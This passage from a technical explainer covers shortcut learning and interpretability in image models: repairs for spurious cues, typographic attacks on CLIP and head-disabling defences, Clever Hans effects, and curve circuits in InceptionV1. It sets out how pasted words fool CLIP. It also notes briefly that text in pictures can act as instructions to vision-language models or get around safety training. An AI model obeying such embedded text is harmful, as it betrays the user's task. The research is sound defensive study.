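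| Repair | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | Fits new weights to balanced pictures | Group labels for enough pictures to build the balanced set |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight in training to groups with high error | The group of every training picture |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue's direction from the activations | Labels for pictures with and without the cue |
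| RR-ClArC | Penalises the network for responding to that direction | The same labels |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | Adds edited pictures to the training set | Someone to judge the edits |

Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO on Waterbirds and two other datasets. P-ClArC is the projection that Anders and colleagues used against the plaster and shirt-collar shortcuts.

CFKD works without group labels. A program changes each picture slightly until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher, who can be a human expert or a reliable model, then decides whether the edited picture belongs to the new category. If the program has only made the watermark bolder, the face is still not smiling, so the edited picture goes into the training set with its original label. The teacher has to recognise a smile but needn't know about the watermark beforehand. The method can work even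 when the training set contains no exceptions to the shortcut, because the edited pictures provide them.

Delzer and Bender found that the three explanation-based methods (the two versions of ClArC and CFKD) generally did better than last-layer retraining and Group DRO, and that CFKD improved networks most consistently. Bender helped develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The study may also have put Group DRO at a disadvantage by applying it to networks that had already learned the shortcut, since people normally use it from the start of training.

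Delzer and Bender also tried to generate labels automatically for the methods that need them, using spectral relevance analysis, which groups heatmaps and had revealed the copyright tag on horse photographs. It worked poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions were very rare. Labelling by hand is often impractical, and it requires someone to have already identified the cue.

Group DRO can help even when the group labels are imperfect. On the celebrity photographs, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a lipstick label and added four irrelevant traits, such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same settings.

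A shortage of exceptions is harder to overcome, because developers also need exceptions to choose between repaired models. If 500 validation pictures include five exceptions, split between two groups, the smaller group has at most two pictures. One more mistake in that group lowers its accuracy by at least 50 percentage points, so the choice of model may depend on luck.

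## Written words in CLIP image models

Many image classifiers are now built on a network that someone else has already trained. One of the most widely used is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, so it also learned to read words in pictures. If someone sticks a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as an iPod. Researchers have traced such mistakes to particular parts of the network and reduced them by disabling some of those parts, although blurring the text in the picture works better. Classifiers built on CLIP can inherit its reliance on text, which is harmful in an archive of X-rays but helpful with photographs of shops.

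### How CLIP chooses a label

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text. An image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns each caption into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders so that a picture's list becomes more similar to its own caption's list and less similar to those of other captions.

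To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of an apple". CLIP then picks the text most similar to the picture. This is zero-shot classification, because it needs no labelled examples of the categories. The similarity between picture x and text t is

s(x, t) = v(x)·u(t) / (|v(x)| |u(t)|),

where v(x) and u(t) are the two lists. To get probabilities, the program multiplies each similarity by a scale factor, takes the exponential and divides by the total.

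Small differences in similarity can therefore decide the answer. Suppose the scale factor is 100 and the only categories are "apple" and "iPod". If a photograph of an apple has a similarity of 0.26 with "apple" and 0.22 with "iPod", the odds are e⁴ to 1 in favour of "apple", which gets a probability of 98%. If a paper label raises the similarity with "iPod" to 0.30, "iPod" gets 98% instead, even though the similarity with "apple" is still 0.26.

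CLIP learned to read as a side effect of learning to match images with captions. Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as a book's title or the name over a shop, so an encoder that responds to those words makes more accurate matches.

### How often a word changes the answer

The apple is one of several examples in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. Researchers call this a typographic attack, in which someone adds text to a picture to change how the model labels it. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* points out that the attack takes only a pen and paper.

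In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) measured how often such attacks succeed. They pasted the same text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, and counted an attack as successful if the target category became the most probable one. Their classifier, a linear model trained on CLIP's image features, labelled 74.2% of the pictures correctly before they added any text.

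| Added text | Target category | Success rate | How the researchers found the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% | Inspecting units |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% | Trying category names |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% | Inspecting units |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% | Inspecting units |

The text changed only 7% to 8% of the pixels. In one example, adding the word "pizza" to a photograph of a chihuahua gave the label "pizza" a probability of 83.7% and reduced "Chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5%. The original probability of "Chihuahua" was low because the classifier had divided most of the rest among similar breeds.

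People also make more mistakes and respond more slowly when a word contradicts what they see, as when the word "green" is printed in red. This is called the Stroop effect. Goh and colleagues tested CLIP on pictures of this kind and found a very high error rate. They note that CLIP, unlike a person, cannot take longer over a harder picture.

### Units for a concept and its name

In 2005, neuroscientists reported a human neuron that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Goh and colleagues found similar units in CLIP and called them multimodal neurons. One responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him, and to the written word "spider". They compare it with a unit in an older network that responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawn faces or text.

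Researchers used three methods to identify what each unit responds to. They found the pictures in a large collection that activated the unit most. They used feature visualisation, which starts from an arbitrary picture and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase the unit's activation. They also turned English words into pictures and recorded which words activated the unit most.

Researchers judged 76% of a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer to be interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and the researchers could not interpret the remaining 6%.

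The interpretation of some units was checked more strictly. For one unit, a person sorted about 650 pictures, which activated it to different degrees, into categories without knowing the activations. More than 90% of the pictures with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Donald Trump. Pictures with weaker activations included people close to him, such as Mike Pence. Looking only at the strongest examples would have made the unit seem more specific than it is.

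These units suggest how a written word changes a label. One unit responds to both piggy banks and text about money, including a row of dollar signs. If a linear classifier has learned to use this unit as evidence for "piggy bank", dollar signs also count as evidence, so it labels a picture of a poodle with dollar signs on it "piggy bank". Such a classifier can depend heavily on single units. Goh and colleagues trained one that used an average of three units per category, and its five best guesses included the right answer for 56.4% of ImageNet pictures.

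This is an outline of a mechanistic explanation, since it identifies a part, what activates it and how it affects the output. A more direct test would be to switch off the money unit and check whether CLIP still labelled the poodle a piggy bank. Explanations based on single units also miss some of what CLIP can do. OpenAI reports that CLIP often recognises photographs taken in San Francisco, but that its researchers found no unit for the city and no neat combination of units that represented it.

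### What the units predicted

The study's list of contributions credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first observing that it was learning to read. Radford proposed typographic attacks after the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify pictures. The team may have made that discovery partly by looking at the network's units, but the discovery itself is a shortcut explanation, and someone who knew only that explanation could have thought of writing "iPod" on an apple.

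Goh and colleagues found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for units sensitive to particular text. They found "iPod", "pizza", "shark" and several others by trying the category names one after another, which required no knowledge of the units. Somebody might have guessed "trash" for a waste container anyway, but testing only category names would not have led to a row of dollar signs. Knowing the mechanism therefore let researchers predict new examples of the failure, although they could have predicted its general form without that knowledge.

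### Disabling the heads that pass on text

The CLIP models in later work are mostly vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. An extra token, the class token, gathers information from the patches, and its final value becomes CLIP's description of the picture. Components called attention heads move this information. Each head gives every patch and the class token itself a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and adds the weighted mixture of their information to the class token.

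In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that carry information about written text. They pasted wrong category names onto ImageNet pictures and trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict the pasted name from the class token. Accuracy was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the end. Information about the object built up gradually. Attention layers tended to add both kinds of information, so the researchers concentrated on the heads.

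They then scored each head on 10,000 photographs with added text at the bottom. For a single picture, the score is

(weight on patches with text) / (weight on all patches).

If a head gives 0.8 of its weight to the class token, 0.12 to patches with text and 0.08 to other patches, the score is 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%. Only a few heads had very high scores, all in the second half of the network.

In the smallest model, the highest-scoring head also gave more weight to the patches in some ordinary ImageNet pictures. The researchers found watermarks and copyright tags in these pictures, so this head responds to the same kind of cue as the source tag on the horse photographs.

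A head may attend to text without changing the label, so Hufe and colleagues tested the selected heads by altering their attention weights. Moving weight from the patches to the class token made the pasted word less effective, and moving it back made the word more effective.

To build the repair, the researchers went through the attention heads from the highest score to the lowest. They disabled a head, by setting its contribution to the class token to zero, if this improved accuracy on pictures with a wrong word. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row had failed to help. They disabled 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model, and no more than about a tenth of the heads in any model.

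The table shows accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories. For comparison, the researchers also left the network unchanged and used a text detector to find and blur the words in each picture.

| CLIP model | Wrong word, original model | Wrong word, heads disabled | Wrong word, text blurred | No added word, original model | No added word, heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (smallest) | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
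| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG (largest) | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 85.1% | 84.7% |

Disabling attention heads recovered between 60% and 73% of the accuracy lost to the wrong word, with almost no loss on ordinary pictures. Blurring the same words recovered more, so the remaining loss cannot all be due to words covering part of the object. Some information about the text must still have reached the output by other routes.

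The repair also worked on photographs of objects with handwritten notes, raising ViT-L's accuracy from 54.4% to 71.0% on one set of 1,000. An earlier method, from *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023), leaves CLIP unchanged and learns an extra token to put before each category name. Neither method is clearly better. Hufe and colleagues found that the earlier method reached 62.2% on those 1,000 photographs, but on another set of 180 it reached 82.8% and their repair reached 60.6%.

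They also tested a version of CLIP adapted to photographs of skin lesions. Adding misleading text lowered its accuracy on one collection from 84.1% to 62.1%, and disabling attention heads raised it to 81.4%. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, perhaps because skin photographs seldom contain text that matters.

Hufe and colleagues say that they could not test the repair against attacks designed to get around it, because an attacker cannot use gradients to optimise added text. This claim is too strong, since an attacker doesn't need gradients. A reasonable test would be to try many words, fonts and positions and keep those that work, much like the search through category names.

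### A repair without labelled pictures

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found text-carrying heads without using category labels. They trained a separate network to break each head's output into many features, only a few of which are active for any picture. For each feature, they compared the pictures that activated it. One feature responded to Siamese cats, and its pictures looked alike. Another responded to pictures with little in common except similar words, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". Heads with many features like the second were candidates for disabling.

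To confirm the candidates, the researchers measured how much each feature depended on patches with text. They then shifted the chosen heads' attention from the patches to the class token. Across five CLIP models and four sets of pictures with misleading text, this improved accuracy by up to 46.9%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most about 1%.

They also tried disabling a head only when it was unusually active. If φ is the size of the head's contribution, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation on pictures without text, the head is disabled when

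(φ − μ) / σ > θ,

where θ is a chosen threshold. With a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a threshold of 2, the program would disable the head when its contribution exceeded 3. This almost eliminated the loss on ordinary pictures. But a useful shop sign can activate a head just as a misleading label does, so the rule mostly protects pictures without text.

### How much the mechanism contributed

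CLIP is still one of the better examples of researchers using a mechanistic explanation to repair a model. They identified eight of 144 attention heads, showed that changing them changed the effect of a written word, and disabled them with little damage to ordinary classification. They could not have identified those heads from an explanation such as "CLIP pays too much attention to text".

However, blurring the text was more accurate than disabling the heads for all five models, and it requires only the shortcut explanation and a text detector. Hufe and colleagues argue that blurring has to be repeated for every picture, whereas they disable the heads once. This makes their method more efficient, but it doesn't show that solving the problem requires knowing the mechanism. They also relied on behaviour to choose the heads, keeping one on the list only if disabling it improved test accuracy.

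Another difference is that the 2021 units were in convolutional versions of CLIP, while the 2025 heads were in vision transformers. The earlier finding made it plausible that text and objects share an internal representation, but nobody found the 2025 repair by tracing the Spider-Man unit back to its inputs. Hufe and colleagues call their set of heads a circuit, although they selected each head individually and did not trace how the heads work together to recognise a word.

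### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

CLIP learned from captions rather than a fixed list of categories, and other models learn from pictures alone. It is less obvious how such unsupervised models could learn shortcuts, because their training data contain no category labels for a cue to predict. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues found shortcuts in several of them in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), later published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

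Their first model was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical pictures and captions. They used its features to train a classifier for COVID-19 on chest X-rays from two sources. The NIH images were all negative, while a public GitHub collection included both positive and negative images. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images in the test set (40%). That rate is imprecise because the sample is small, but the contrast with the NIH images is large.

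To see what the features responded to, the researchers used BiLRP, an existing method that extends relevance propagation from single pictures to pairs. The similarity of two pictures is the sum of the products of their features:

similarity = h₁h₁′ + h₂h₂′ + …

The method divides each product of feature values among pairs of regions, one from each image. If two X-rays both have a value of 3 for a feature that responds to text and 1 for a feature that responds to cloudy lungs, their similarity is 9 + 1 = 10, and 90% of it comes from the text feature. For two real COVID-19 images, much of the similarity came from annotations written on both.

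Kauffmann and colleagues then examined CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins on ImageNet pictures of trucks and fish. Barlow Twins, like SimCLR, learns by matching altered versions of the same picture. CLIP treated two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a text logo in the corner, a cue Anders and colleagues had already found in a network trained with labels. The other two models responded to the trucks. In the fish pictures, all three responded strongly to the people and hardly at all to the fish, much as BagNet had used human fingers to recognise a tench.

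To measure the effect, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each model's features. The supervised network had learned from category labels. They tested the truck classifiers on pictures that all had the logo, and the fish classifiers on pictures that all contained people, with the categories rebalanced.

| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
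|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The supervised network also lost two points on fish with people, so some of that drop may be because those pictures are harder. The truck result is clearer. When the researchers removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, accuracy with the logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original pictures did not fall.

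Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such shortcuts come more from the learning method than from the data. This is plausible, since text in a picture helps to match it to its caption, and a person in the middle of a picture helps to match two crops of it. But CLIP also learned from different pictures than SimCLR and Barlow Twins did, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

### Better pictures and missed defects

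The same study covers anomaly detection, in which a program learns what flawless products look like and flags anything unusual. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found that every detector it examined sometimes relied on irrelevant features. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple detector that compares a new picture x with the pictures u of flawless products and computes the squared distance

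‖x − u‖² = Σₚ (xₚ − uₚ)²

over all pixels p. The anomaly score is roughly the smallest of these distances. On five kinds of product, including bottles and pills, the average F1 score was 0.92. F1 combines the share of flagged products that are faulty with the share of faulty products that the detector flags, and a perfect detector scores 1.

Heatmaps showed that defects contributed most to the scores, but fine detail in the background also contributed. The researchers then changed only how the photographs were shrunk, replacing a crude method with one that smooths fine detail. F1 fell to 0.80, and the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. The F1 of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that uses a pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

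Better pictures can make a detector worse if its threshold stays the same. Suppose background noise adds 20 to every score, a defect adds 12, and the detector flags scores above 26. A faulty product scores 32. If smoothing reduces the noise to 5, the faulty product scores 17 and passes inspection. A new threshold would fix this example, so part of the measured drop may come from an outdated threshold rather than an inability to detect the defect. Kauffmann and colleagues instead blurred the pictures before the detector received them, which gave the simple detector an F1 of 0.94 with the old shrinking method and 0.93 with the new one.

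### How classifiers inherit a shortcut

A classifier built on a pretrained model usually receives only the model's features h(x) for an image x. If the classifier is linear, its score is w·h(x) + b. If a written word changes the features by v, the score changes by w·v, whatever the classifier is meant to recognise. The word affects the score unless w·v is zero, and training does not push w·v towards zero when text helps to predict the label in the training data.

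Every classifier built on CLIP can use written words in the image as a cue, but how much it relies on them depends on its own training. Retraining the last layer corrected most mistakes on Waterbirds, and a similar correction might make a CLIP-based classifier ignore text. Retraining would not help where the pretrained model has discarded the intended feature. For example, if the features describe the angler but not the fish, no choice of last-layer weights w can make the classifier detect the fish.

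*How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, calls such models a "single point of failure". PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP, and the COVID-19 classifier inherited it from PubMedCLIP. Kauffmann and colleagues argue for correcting the shared model, because otherwise the developers of every later classifier must find and correct the same fault.

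Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal the problem because their pictures contain the cue in its usual place. In ImageNet, a logo on a garbage truck helps identify the truck, so a model that uses the logo scores higher. In the table, CLIP is more accurate than the supervised network on original truck pictures, at 85.0% against 83.8%, so someone choosing a model by that score would pick CLIP. With the logo on every picture, however, the supervised network is more accurate by almost three points.

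### When reading is the right thing to do

Text in an image is a shortcut when the designers want the classifier to recognise the object whatever is written on it, or when the text comes from how people collected the pictures, as with annotations on X-rays. However, a classifier that sorts photographs of shops into bakeries and pharmacies should use the text on the signs. The word "Police" on the side of a van is also close to the intended feature, because the lettering is part of what makes it a police van.

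CLIP's classification of an apple with an "iPod" label as an iPod may not be a mistake. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and a person who posted that photograph might well mention an iPod in the caption. The classification is a mistake when someone uses CLIP to name objects, but the list of categories also does not include the best answer, an apple with a label that says "iPod".

A repair that disables reading makes a model worse in these cases. Hufe and colleagues tested their altered models on photographs of single words, with a short list of possible answers for each. Accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% for the smallest model and from 74.8% to 54.5% for the largest. They say the altered models are unsuitable for tasks that benefit from reading. The ordinary accuracy figures hardly changed, so they don't reflect this loss.

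### Current vision-language models

Misleading text also affects vision-language models, which often use CLIP or a similar encoder. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites the SCAM benchmark, in which misleading words in pictures reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%. Handwritten and digitally added words had similar effects. SCAM first appeared in 2025, so most of the models it tested are older than the ones companies now offer.

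Text in a picture can do more than change the label these models give. *QuISE* (2026) describes earlier attacks in which such text acted as an instruction, replaced the user's task or got around safety training. Its own defence targets text that is irrelevant to the user's question. This distinction is sensible because the same picture may require reading for one question, such as the price on a menu, but not for another, such as which animal is beside the menu.

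Repairs inside CLIP may not carry over fully to vision-language models. Hufe and colleagues stop certain heads from writing to the class token, but many vision-language models also use the patch tokens, which still contain the text. Similar repairs may still help, since *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports substantial gains in question answering after changes to the encoders of several large vision-language models. Outside researchers can't change the encoders of closed commercial models, so they can only test these models by editing the pictures or the questions.

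## Curve and car detectors inside an image classifier

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. Researchers traced how certain units inside it come to respond to curves and to cars, and found weights arranged much as one would expect in a curve or car detector. This supports the obvious description of those units, unlike the earlier cases, where a closer look usually weakened the obvious description of the classifier. But these descriptions cover only single units, and most of the network still has no such explanation.

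### Features and circuits

InceptionV1 learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed studying it the way biologists study cells, one unit and one connection at a time. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

- A network consists of features that people can understand, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A feature may correspond to one unit or to a weighted combination of units in the same layer.
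- Weights connect features into circuits, and people can understand those too.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

They called their evidence for the last claim anecdotal. They had also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, but had not compared the networks systematically.

Olah and colleagues were partly responding to researchers who thought that image classifiers recognise little more than texture. They point out that people often lack clear language to distinguish a detector for an object from a detector for a texture that usually accompanies it. The two detectors might respond to almost the same photographs, but their weights should differ.

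### Ten units that respond to curves

Nearly everyone accepts that early layers detect edges, but many researchers doubt that later layers detect things like ears. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) therefore chose curves, which are slightly more complex than edges, as the test case for *Curve Detectors*. They studied ten units in an early layer called mixed3b, each of which responds to curves in a particular orientation. Nobody had trained the network to find curves, since the labels named only categories such as dog breeds.

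| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Adjust a picture's pixels to activate a unit as strongly as possible | The picture shows curves every time |
| Label over 800 pictures by hand without seeing how strongly they activate one unit | Strong activations go with clear curves, and weaker ones often with flat, tilted or broken curves |
| Rotate photographs that activate a unit | Its response fades and the unit for the next orientation responds instead |
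| Draw artificial curves | The best drawings activate a unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average |
| Draw angles and gradually round them off | The response grows as the angle becomes more like a curve |

No single test would have been enough to show what the units detect. One unit responds very strongly to a drawing of a simple arc, so it doesn't detect clocks specifically. Someone who looked only at the photographs that activate it most strongly might conclude that it does, because many of them show clocks.

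Drawings can also mislead about what a unit detects. One unit in the next layer responded to drawings of upward-facing curves, but also to curves at two other angles. This was puzzling until researchers tested it on photographs, where it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues acknowledge that calling such a unit a curve detector is partly a matter of judgement.

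The evidence is weakest for low activations. The unit the researchers examined most closely is active in only about 11% of cases, and then usually weakly. They multiplied each activation level by how often it occurs to estimate how much it matters. For example, an activation of 100 that occurs once in 100 cases adds as much to the unit's average output as an activation of 10 that occurs once in 10. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output.

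Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise. When they visualised the earlier units that contributed to the weak activations, they often saw faint curves that the labeller had missed. They may be right, but many of those earlier units themselves detect lines and small curves, so the visualisations might show curves where there are none. It is safer to say that a strong activation reliably indicates a curve than that curves explain everything the unit does.

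The curve units are largely insensitive to brightness and colour, but barely visible changes to the orientation or curvature of a drawn curve can change a unit's activation by several standard deviations. "It detects curves" therefore describes the general pattern well, but there are exceptions that a person looking at the drawings would not expect.

### How the weights assemble a curve

A unit in a convolutional network adds up the activations of earlier units at nearby positions:

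activation = max(0, b + Σᵢ Σₚ wᵢ(p) aᵢ(p)),

where aᵢ(p) is the activation of earlier unit i at position p, wᵢ(p) is the weight on it, and b is a constant. For the curve units, p ranges over a grid of 5 by 5 positions. A positive weight means that the earlier unit excites the later one, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traces the curve units back to the input. The first layer responds to edges at different angles. The following layers combine these edges into short lines, then longer lines and small curves, and finally the larger curves of mixed3b.

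The last step is the easiest to see in the weights. In the 5 by 5 grid of weights connecting an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation, the large positive values lie along an arc, with small or negative values around it. The later detector therefore responds when small curves line up along a larger one. The weights from early detectors for curves that bend the opposite way are negative along the same arc.

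Curve units with different orientations have the same pattern of weights, rotated. This is strong evidence that the units detect curves. Convolution makes a network use the same weights at every position but not at every angle, so training had to find each rotated version separately. Training would be unlikely to produce rotated copies of a curve-shaped pattern in units that detected something else.

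The early curve detectors respond weakly to curves that bend the opposite way, which Cammarata and colleagues call an echo. The units in mixed3b have no echo, and the negative weights may also explain why. In an invented example, early detectors at five points along an arc each output 1 for a curve in their own orientation and 0.3 for the opposite one. A later unit adds the outputs of the detectors for its own orientation, subtracts those of the opposite detectors, and subtracts another 1.

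| Curve in the picture | Own detectors | Opposite detectors | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same orientation | 5 | 1.5 | 5 − 1.5 − 1 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Opposite orientation | 1.5 | 5 | 1.5 − 5 − 1 = −4.5 | 0 |

Without the inhibition, the opposite curve would give 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the echo would remain.

This account simplifies the network a little. The grids that Olah and colleagues display combine two successive steps of the calculation and leave out the rule between them that sets negative values to zero. The researchers also do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

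### Windows above and wheels below

The car detector is in the next layer, mixed4c. According to Olah and colleagues, it uses earlier window and wheel detectors, and responds to windows at the top of the area it covers and wheels at the bottom. Unlike BagNet, it therefore depends on where the parts are as well as which parts are present.

A simple set of weights could produce this behaviour. For example, the weights could be +1 for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, and −1 for windows at the bottom and wheels at the top. An upright car then scores 1 + 1 = 2, and an upside-down car scores −2, which becomes 0. If windows and wheels appear in both places, the positive and negative contributions cancel. The unit would therefore respond to car parts only when they were in roughly the right arrangement.

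The network detects dog heads in a more elaborate way. Over several layers, one set of units detects heads facing left and a mirrored set detects heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. Later units respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues were surprised, because the network could have classified dogs by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

These circuits are good evidence that InceptionV1 computes more than texture, but they do not show how much these other computations affect the final label. InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, had a shape bias of only 31% in the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. A network can therefore contain detectors for curves and for the arrangement of car parts and still classify mostly by texture when texture and shape conflict.

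### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

A convincing account of a circuit can still leave out something essential, so *Curve Circuits* tested its account by setting the weights of a blank network by hand to match it. The resulting artificial units responded to drawn curves in approximately the same way as the classifier's learned ones, across a range of sizes and orientations.

Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, treats this research as a model case of mechanistic explanation. The researchers divided the system into parts, worked out what each part did, and put them back together to see whether they reproduced the behaviour. Rabiza concludes that the resulting account accurately describes how the circuit is organised.

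The result supports the account's main outline better than its details. Unlike the natural units, the hand-built ones were not robust to changes in colour and texture, so some of the weights the researchers left out probably matter for real photographs. Matching responses to drawn curves is also a weaker test than replacing the classifier's curve units with the hand-built ones and checking whether it stays accurate on photographs.

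### Describing units by logical formulas

Studying units by hand is slow, so Mu and Andreas (2020) automated part of the work in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. They described the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. They used pictures in which people had already marked the pixels belonging to each of 1,105 concepts, including objects, colours and types of scene.

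For each unit, they marked the 0.5% of pixels where it was most active, and compared this area with the area covered by a concept:

IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one area).

IoU stands for intersection over union, and a perfect match scores 1. A program then combined concepts with "and", "or" and "not" into formulas of up to ten concepts, keeping the ten best formulas at each step.

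An earlier method that allowed only one concept had labelled one unit "bullring". The longer formula included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields, and raised the unit's IoU from 0.05 to 0.17. "Bullring" was therefore much too narrow a label for a unit that responds to many kinds of sports field.

On average, IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, which is still a poor match. If a unit and its formula each covered 1,000 pixels, an IoU of 0.099 would mean they shared only about 180. Part of the mismatch may come from enlarging a coarse grid of activations to the size of the picture, which blurs the edges. Even so, the formulas leave much of each unit's behaviour unexplained.

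Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to predict mistakes. The layer they studied feeds the final scores, so they could see which units contributed most to each category. One unit that contributed to "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, which gave them a test few people would have thought of without looking at the units. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the label changed from "corridor" to "clean room".

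The igloo did not have this effect in other networks, so the mistake seems to be specific to this one. In another example, a unit that contributed to "swimming hole" responded to water that was not blue. Making the water blue changed the label to "grotto" in several networks, which suggests that they had all learned the same bias from the training pictures.

Mu and Andreas give no overall success rate, so their examples show that such predictions can succeed but not how often. For a few examples, they varied the size and position of the pasted object. Very small objects usually left the label unchanged. Otherwise, the igloo worked quite reliably. They also pasted a cradle into a street, expecting its vertical rails to produce the label "fire escape", but this worked less reliably.

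The formulas describe when a unit is active, and Mu and Andreas warn against treating them as proof of what causes the activation. They add that the method can find only concepts that someone has labelled in the pictures. The collection had no label for vertical rails, so the formula for a unit that responds to them was "cradle or bus or fire escape", and a person had to work out what these had in common. A copyright tag would not appear in any formula unless someone had labelled the tags.

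### Units with several meanings

Some units have no single description. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether these shared some subtle property and concluded that they did not. They call such units polysemantic. CLIP's multimodal units, by contrast, respond to one concept in several forms.

Polysemantic units are common. Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. These units make circuits much harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the connection between them could stand for any of 25 relationships.

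The car detector suggests why such units exist. In the next layer, the network spreads the information about cars over several units that mostly respond to dogs, rather than keeping a separate unit for cars. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and think it lets a network store more features than it has units.

A small example shows how this can work. Suppose there are four units, and each feature activates two of them. There are six possible pairs, so four units can represent six features. If "dog" activates units 1 and 2 and "car" activates units 3 and 4, a later unit can detect dogs by computing

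a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄.

A dog alone gives 2, a car alone gives −2, and any of the other four features alone gives 0. But a dog and a car at the same position give 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the later unit misses the dog. This works well as long as dogs and cars rarely appear in the same place. Someone who studied only unit 1 would find that it responded to three different features and might conclude that it was meaningless.

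### The work involved and the share explained

Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the curve units in about a week, but spent months on them. They say they understood the basics at first glance and spent most of the time on the details. Those details included much of the evidence that would persuade a sceptic.

Rabiza points out that this work covers only a small part of InceptionV1. The researchers studied ten units in the fifth convolutional layer, while the whole network has 22 layers and between five and six million parameters. Rabiza also doubts that studying the remaining units one by one would be enough, because in some systems the parts depend so heavily on each other that studying them separately explains little.

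Programs can narrow the search. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes an algorithm that scores each connection in AlexNet by its contribution to one category and removes the lowest-scoring ones. The typical category needed only 5.0% of the connections to keep 85% of the full network's score on a measure of how well the circuit can replace the original. But AlexNet has about 60 million weights, so even a small percentage may be far more than a person can read. A list of important connections also doesn't show what any of them computes.

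### Separating mixed features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate features in superposition. It receives the activations x of many units at one position in a picture and tries to rebuild them as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

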